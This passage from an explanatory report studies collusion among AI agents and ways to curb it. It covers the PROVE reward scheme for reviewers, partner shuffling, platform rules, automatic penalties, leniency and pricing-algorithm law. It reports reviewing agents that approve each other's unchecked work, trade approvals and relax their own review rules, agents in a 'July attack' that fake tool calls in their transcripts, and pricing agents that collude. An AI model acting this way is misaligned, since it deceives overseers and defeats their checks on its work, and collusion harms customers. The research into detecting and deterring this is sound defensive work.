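PROVE (Protocol Reinforcement from Verified Evidence) targets the incentive that led reviewing agents to accept each other's work without the required log. It changes only the reward used to update the model, so the agents still receive the game's usual feedback during training.

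| Evidence | Reward for accepting | Reward for rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log arrived, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

An agent without the log always does better by rejecting the work than by approving it, however likely the work is to be correct. A correct verdict with the log earns more than a rejection without it, so the agent has a reason to obtain the log. The reward for a verdict does not depend on the partner's verdict, so agents cannot increase their rewards by trading approvals. A simple program checks whether the log arrived by cutting it into 50-character pieces and requiring at least 99 per cent of them to appear word for word in the partner's messages.

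A developer might prefer to keep rewarding correct verdicts and add a fine for harmful approvals. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a mistaken one loses 1, and accepting wrong work costs a further fine h. If the work is correct with probability p, the expected rewards are

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + h)

reject: (1 − p) − p.

Rejecting is better only when

h > (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

When the work is correct 87 per cent of the time (p = 0.87), the fine must exceed 1.48/0.13, or about 11.4. A fine of 11 would still be too low, because accepting would lose 0.69 on average, less than the 0.74 lost by rejecting. The required fine rises to 36 at 95 per cent and 196 at 99 per cent, so a developer would have to raise it as the agents improved. Luo and colleagues add that with such large fines, a few rare events would dominate the training signal.

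### Credit for each call

Each run involves hundreds of calls to the model, but only two per episode are verdicts. PROVE rewards each call for the outcome it influences.

| Call | Reward |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The reward for that verdict |
| Message to the partner | The average reward for both agents' verdicts |
| Private note | The reward for the agent's verdict in the next episode |
| Work on the agent's own task | +1 if its answer is correct, −1 if not |

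The training method, a version of GRPO, runs each task four times and compares each call with the corresponding call in the other runs. If an agent accepts without the log in one run and rejects in the other three, the rewards are −1, 0, 0 and 0. Training discourages the acceptance because its reward is below the average of −0.25, and reinforces the rejections because theirs are above it.

Giving each run a single score could reinforce unsupported acceptances. Suppose three of four runs contain one unsupported acceptance each and the fourth contains two. The first three score above average, so training would reinforce everything in them, including the unsupported acceptances. Call-by-call comparison avoids this, but like other forms of GRPO, it can reinforce rejections only if some of the runs contain them.

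The reward for an agent's own task matters because the same model does the work and reviews it. In a six-episode test, untrained agents approved each other's work in 43.3 per cent of episodes and solved 85.8 per cent of their tasks. After four updates without the reward, agents approved each other's work in 25.0 per cent of episodes and solved 80.8 per cent of their tasks. With the reward, they approved each other's work in 8.3 per cent of episodes and solved 86.7 per cent of their tasks.

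### Results of training reviewers

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B for 12 updates on 192 runs of six episodes each, and tested it on ten task sequences it had not trained on. They also tested the trained model with a reworded rule and with different message limits. Task success in the table covers all runs, whether or not agents could send the log.

| Test | Mutual approval, before and after training | Task success, before and after training |
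|---|---|---|
| Original rule, ten episodes | 65.0% → 1.0% | 87.0% → 86.5% |
| Reworded rule, six episodes | 51.7% → 0.0% | 84.6% → 83.8% |
| 100-character messages, six episodes | 40.0% → 0.0% | 87.9% → 86.7% |
| 400-character messages, six episodes | 51.7% → 1.7% | 86.7% → 86.2% |

The small drop in task success in the main test could be due to chance, but the data do not rule out a loss of up to about 5 percentage points. The effect on mutual approval also lasted beyond the length of the training runs. In episodes seven to ten, the rate fell from 97.5 to 2.5 per cent.

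Training one agent of a pair was enough to prevent most mutual approval. When a trained agent worked with an untrained one, both accepted in 8.5 per cent of episodes, and never in the first three. But the untrained agent's behaviour barely changed, so an overseer would still have to distrust half the verdicts.

The trained agents rejected more often, so they received more than three times as much feedback that a rejection was wrong. After such feedback, they wrote a note relaxing the rule 32 per cent of the time, down from 78 per cent before training. They accepted in the next episode after 9 per cent of those notes, down from 72 per cent. Where the untrained agent had reinterpreted the rule as requiring "sufficient evidence", the trained one planned to ask for the log in exact pieces.

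In the main test, both agents approved in only one episode, which involved an explicit offer to reciprocate. After seven rejections, one agent wrote that it might "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". Its partner signalled acceptance and both approved, but both went back to rejecting in the next episode.

When the log could not arrive, the trained agents rejected almost all the work, even though 87 per cent of it was correct. They followed the rule, but this did not make them useful reviewers. The runs in which agents could send the log are a better test of whether training improves review, and the gains there were smaller. Acceptances without the log fell from 47.5 to 33.0 per cent of verdicts, or from 35.0 to 21.0 per cent under the looser check that ignores formatting.

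The reported percentages imply that trained agents in these runs accepted 15 of 28 wrong pieces of work, compared with 18 of 26 before training. In seven of those 15 cases, the agents had the complete log and still missed the mistake. PROVE made the agents much better at following the rule, but only slightly better at catching errors when following it was possible.

### What PROVE needs

PROVE needs a rule that states what evidence each decision requires, and an environment that can check whether that evidence arrived. Luo and colleagues suggest approving code only after its tests pass, or accepting an analysis only after receiving the underlying data. A rule does not qualify if assessing the evidence takes judgement, such as deciding whether an argument is convincing. The training tasks must also have known answers, because the rewards depend on whether the work was correct.

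The check must be outside the agents' control. In the July attack, agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts, so a log that an agent can edit is not reliable evidence. Signed tool outputs, or logs that agents can add to but not change, would be harder to fake.

The evidence so far comes from one model in one environment, and Luo and colleagues leave open whether learning one review rule helps an agent follow a different one. Later training could also undo the effect. If a company later rewarded its reviewers for how often their verdicts were correct, it would bring back the incentive to approve work without checking it.

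## Changing who meets whom, platform rules and penalties

CURB and PROVE help only someone who controls how the agents learn. An online marketplace does not train its sellers' pricing programs, but it can decide which sellers compete for the same customers, what those sellers can see about each other, and what happens to any that overcharge.

### Keeping or changing the partner

Arslan and colleagues tested whether it matters who meets whom. They trained groups of four agents in the 2020 market, with sixteen two-seller markets running at once. Each agent had a small language model attached, but a Q-learning table set the prices. In half of the runs, agent A always faced B, and C always faced D. In the other half, they re-paired the four agents at random about every 50 rounds. They also varied whether agents could see their rival's past prices and whether they could send messages. Five runs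 of each combination gave twenty pairs of runs to compare.

The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis method before the first run, so they could not pick the most favourable comparison afterwards. The table marks the registered comparisons.

| Effect of keeping the same partner | Difference | 95% interval | Registered in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit index, average over training | +0.27 | 0.20 to 0.35 | Yes |
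| Response to a forced price cut, beyond ordinary competition | +1.48 | −1.50 to 4.75 | Yes |
| Profit index, rival's prices hidden | +0.30 | 0.24 to 0.35 | No |
| Profit index at the end of training, rival's prices hidden | +0.52 | 0.42 to 0.62 | No |
| Profit index at the end of training, rival's prices visible | +0.15 | −0.13 to 0.46 | No |

Keeping the same partner raised profits in all 20 pairs of runs. In an unregistered replication with plain Q-learning agents, it raised profits in all 25 sets of runs, by 0.31 on average.

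The test of enforcement was inconclusive. It measured how many price steps the rival dropped after a forced cut, summed over 25 rounds, minus the drop that a seller maximising only its current profit would have made. The researchers had decided that a difference of 4 would matter, and the interval includes both 4 and zero. They also knew beforehand that the test had only about an even chance of detecting a difference of that size.

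The results with hidden prices are more informative about punishment, because keeping the same partner also raised profits when agents could not see a rival's price cut and respond to it. The next table gives the average profit index over training for agents without messages, all of which started at 0.39.

| | Same partner | Shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's prices visible | 0.67 | 0.47 |
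| Rival's prices hidden | 0.53 | 0.26 |

A marketplace that hid prices but kept the same two sellers together would therefore lose much of the possible benefit. With prices hidden, a price cut of about 0.09 would have immediately raised a seller's profit from 80 per cent of the starting points tested for fixed pairs. The rival would not have responded, so nothing deterred the cut, but the agents had failed to find it. A forced-deviation test would detect no punishment in these markets, whereas a regret audit would flag most of the prices.

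Spontaneous coupling, in which the value estimates of two learners rise and fall together, could explain this. The researchers tested further predictions of this explanation, and about half held. One of the more useful checks used only two agents, so that re-pairing always brought back the same rival. The effect disappeared, which suggests that it depends on the identity of the partner and not on the interruption. But an agent that meets several rivals may instead learn to respond to their average behaviour, which is more competitive, and this would also explain the result.

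A marketplace might not need to shuffle sellers often. In exploratory runs with plain Q-learning agents, re-pairing with a one-in-four chance after each episode lowered profits as much as re-pairing every time. Giving each agent about three permanent partners also seemed to remove most of the effect, though the estimate is imprecise.

It is less clear how long the benefit lasts when sellers can see each other's prices. After a million rounds, keeping the same partner still raised the plain agents' profit index by 0.77 with hidden prices, but by only 0.22 with visible ones. In an exploratory test of prompted language models, two sizes of Qwen2.5 earned more with a fixed partner when the prompt omitted the rival's price. When the prompt included the price, the smaller model showed an effect in one set of runs but not in the next. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B charged high prices regardless of which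 partner they faced.

Shuffling partners is possible only where someone assigns them. A marketplace can vary which sellers it displays together, but nobody can give two petrol stations on the same road new competitors by reassigning them. Shuffling is also a weak remedy for agents that approve each other's work without checking it, because in Cahyono's experiments the practice usually returned with a new partner while the reward continued.

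### Rules that favour the seller that cuts its price

A marketplace can also make price cuts more profitable. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that steer shoppers towards cheaper sellers. The simplest rule is to show each shopper only the cheapest products. Competing sellers then cut their prices to cost to be displayed, but colluding sellers can still agree on a high price and let the platform choose between them at random. The theory predicts that the colluding sellers' price falls a little, but not enough to compensate shoppers for the smaller choice.

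A second rule gives a seller that cuts its price a lasting advantage. The platform displays only the cheapest seller and keeps displaying that seller until it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. This weakens the threat of a price war, because a rival must undercut by a wide margin to take back any customers.

Suppose the margin is 0.30, each unit costs 1, and neither of two sellers can charge less than cost. They agree to charge 1.80, the best price for a single displayed product, and each is on display half the time. Under the 2020 market's demand formula, each earns an average of 0.276 per period. If one seller charges slightly less, it wins the display. It can then lower its price to 1.30 and keep the display forever, since a rival would have to charge less than 1 to displace it. At 1.30 it earns 0.283 per period, more than its share of the cartel's profit,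 so the agreement isn't worth keeping however patient the sellers are.

The simulated effects in the table come from Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest's 2020 working paper of the same title. The sellers are pairs of Q-learning agents. Consumer surplus is the benefit shoppers get from a purchase beyond the price they pay. Products in the first market differ as much as in the 2020 experiment, while those in the second are close substitutes.

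| Rule and market | Change in price | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Show the cheapest, distinct products | −7% | −7% |
| Show the cheapest, close substitutes | −8% | +35% |
| Lasting advantage, distinct products | −18% | +25% |
| Lasting advantage, close substitutes | −15% | +75% |

The figures for the lasting advantage are the best results, which came from applying the rule to 96 or 99 per cent of shoppers and showing the rest both products. When the rule applied to everyone, prices jumped back up. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to a learning problem. A seller that nobody sees earns nothing over a wide range of prices, so it gets no feedback showing that a lower price would help.

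The rule worked better when the agents could observe which seller currently had the advantage, raising consumer surplus by up to 50 per cent in the market with distinct products. A platform that adopts such a rule should therefore tell sellers about it, so that they can design their programs for it. The results also depend on how the agents learn. With distinct products and the rule applied to 70 per cent of shoppers, the lasting advantage benefited consumers in 68 per cent of the combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, compared with 13 per cent for the simple rule.

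Platforms may not want to adopt either rule, because many take a share of sellers' revenue and the rules lowered revenue per shopper in these simulations. With distinct products, a platform using the lasting advantage for 70 per cent of shoppers would break even only if each 1 per cent rise in consumer surplus attracted about 2 per cent more shoppers. With close substitutes, 0.3 per cent more shoppers would be enough. The *Supplement to “Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms”* (2023) adds that a platform can gain even with a fixed number of shoppers if sellers' costs are high, because a cartel's price is then above the level that maximises revenue.

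Other rules hide fewer products. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022), the platform uses sellers' current prices to set a threshold and does not display any seller that charges more. In theory, one such rule makes the market competitive while keeping every seller on display. But *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) finds that recommender systems designed to maximise profit strengthen collusion among pricing algorithms.

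### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with a ban backed by automatic penalties. Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce, and each firm could make a different good more cheaply. An earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues had found that such firms tend to divide the market, with each concentrating on its cheaper good.

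In one condition, both prompts contained a fixed text forbidding collusion and market division. In another, the experimenters published a "governance graph", a list of the possible statuses of a firm and the rules for moving between them. A program checked each round's output for signs of market division, such as one firm dominating the market for a good. A firm could move from good standing to a warning, then to fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally to a suspension, for example for five rounds. It could regain good standing by changing its output. Each firm read a notice of its status before choosing its output.

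The experiment used three models, alone and in mixed pairs, with 90 runs per condition. Each run received a score from 0 to 4, where 4 is severe collusion.

| Condition | Average score | Runs with a score of 3 or 4 | Runs with a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Enforced penalties | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The penalties lowered the average score for all six pairings of models, more through frequent use than through threat alone. 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning, fine or suspension, and the program issued 427 fines in all. Mixed pairs of models colluded about as much as identical ones.

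Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a standard condition for deterrence. If p is the chance that the monitor catches collusion, S the expected loss from the penalties that follow, and Δπ the extra profit per round from colluding, deterrence requires

p × S ≥ Δπ.

If collusion earns an extra 100 per round and the monitor has an even chance of catching it, the penalty must be at least 200 for the expected loss to match the gain.

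These scores measure how unevenly the firms divide production, which is also what the monitor penalised, so they do not show that customers benefited. In Lin and colleagues' market, the price of a good is 100 minus half of the total output, and the two firms' costs are 40 and 50 per unit. In the Nash equilibrium, the firms together produce about 73 units of each good, at a price of 63.3. The agents often settled near 80 units from the cheaper firm and 5 from the other. That split would score 4, but the price would be 57.5, lower than in the Nash equilibrium. Profits fell by 16 per cent under the enforced rules, but the fines account for part of that.

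Written bans do not fail in every market either. This ban raised GPT-5 Mini's average score from 2.93 to 3.60, but Keppo and colleagues found that an instruction not to collude cut the same model's prices almost to cost. A model may be more likely to identify a high price as collusion than to identify a problem with making more of the good it produces cheaply.

### Penalties that grow with the overcharge

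Garra compared three measures in the pricing market, using DeepSeek-V3.1 agents with the profit and sales prompts from Fish and colleagues' experiment. The first was a warning in the prompt that the market was monitored. The second reduced a seller's profit in each period by

detection probability × accumulated overcharge.

The detection probability rose with the average price, and the overcharge built up while a seller charged more than the Nash price. The agents did not know the formula and saw only their reduced profit. The third measure added a seller that picked random prices around the Nash price. The table gives a collusion index based on prices, with seven runs for each prompt and measure.

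| Measure | Index, profit prompt | Index, sales prompt | Runs above the Nash price, profit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty on overcharging | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

The warning did help here, but the penalty helped more. With the profit prompt, the penalty averaged less than 5 per cent of profit in the last 50 periods. It is tied to the overcharge, following an economic model by Harrington in which a fixed fine leaves a cartel's long-run price unchanged, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. The regulator doesn't have to prove how the sellers reached their prices, but must know the market well enough to calculate the Nash price.

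Adding a third seller had the largest effect, even after Garra adjusted the index for the lower Nash price in a market with an extra competitor. Part of the effect is ordinary competition, and prices fell below the level that would have been best for the two firms. A regulator would also have to run a real business to add such a seller. The ranking is only suggestive because it comes from so few runs and one model.

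### Leniency for agents that report

Competition authorities rely heavily on insiders to expose cartels. Idowu and colleagues describe the European truck cartel, where one member, MAN, revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion. They propose a similar scheme for AI agents, in which the first to report a collusive pattern escapes punishment and keeps or improves its reward, while agents that report later receive less.

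The earlier example of two agents that review each other shows what such a scheme can and cannot do. Mutual silence paid 3 per round, reporting a silent partner paid 5, and mutual reporting paid 1. If the overseer adds a one-off bonus b for the first report, the threat of permanent retaliation keeps the agents silent only when

δ ≥ (2 + b)/(4 + b).

A bonus of 4 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, and a bonus of 16 raises it to 0.9. The threshold never reaches 1, so agents that are patient enough would still stay silent.

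Protecting the agent from retaliation works better. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee for pricing agents. The first seller to cut its price has its revenue guaranteed by the authority if the others then try to punish it. In the reviewing example, the overseer could top up the reporter's later rewards to 3 per round. Reporting would then be worth 5 now and 3 in every later round, which beats silence at any discount factor. If the guarantee leads sellers to compete from the start, the authority never has to pay. But agents might learn to take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards.

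Leniency works by turning accomplices against each other, so it does little when an agent has no accomplices, as with most of the agents that approved each other's unchecked work. Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent trained into a collusive pattern may have no internal representation of collusion to report. An agent that does report may give only a summary or a probability that the overseer cannot check, and it could also file false reports against competitors.

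A reporting channel could still be useful without a reward. The few July agents that considered alerting a human did not do so, partly because they saw no easy way to do it.

Leniency and sanctions are both harder to apply when an agent's memory and identity can be changed. A penalty works on a learning agent only if the agent retains some effect of it, but a developer can reset the agent or restore a copy made before the offence. A banned agent can also return as a slightly modified version with a clean record. Idowu and colleagues regard it as an open question when a modified agent counts as a new one.

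Some of the survey's proposals also conflict. It suggests giving agents changing pseudonyms to prevent stable partnerships, which would also make it harder to retaliate against an agent that reports. But trust scores and escalating penalties require a stable identity. An overseer could have both by keeping a permanent record of each agent's identity that the other agents cannot see.

For commercial agents, the simplest answer is to hold the firm responsible, since the firm stays the same whichever version of the agent it runs. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the firm's control, like an employee, so a firm cannot escape liability by blaming its software.

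### What counts as an agreement

Holding the firm responsible helps only if its conduct is unlawful. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits a "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Matching prices without an agreement does not violate Section 1. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

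Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between firms, decisions by their associations and "concerted practices". The EU's Court of Justice has defined concerted practices, which can exist without an agreement, as coordination in which firms knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. But the court also allows each firm to adapt independently to what its competitors do, and a program that learns from market prices may be adapting in this way.

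The sellers in Anthropic's simulation that agreed on minimum prices in private messages come closest to what these laws prohibit, provided a court attributes the messages to the firms. The agents in the fixed-partner experiment, which exchanged no messages and could not see their rival's prices, are furthest from it. Arslan and colleagues note that even Harrington's proposed ban on algorithms that reward and punish would not cover these agents, and they consider the law on concerted practices unsettled for such cases.

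Two American states have passed laws on pricing algorithms. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt the prices the algorithm recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to rented housing. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from several landlords.

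Both laws mainly target firms that share a pricing service. If two firms each prompted the same language model with public prices, the model might meet California's definition of a common algorithm, but a plaintiff would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion. If each firm trained its own agent and the agents arrived at high prices by themselves, neither law would clearly apply.
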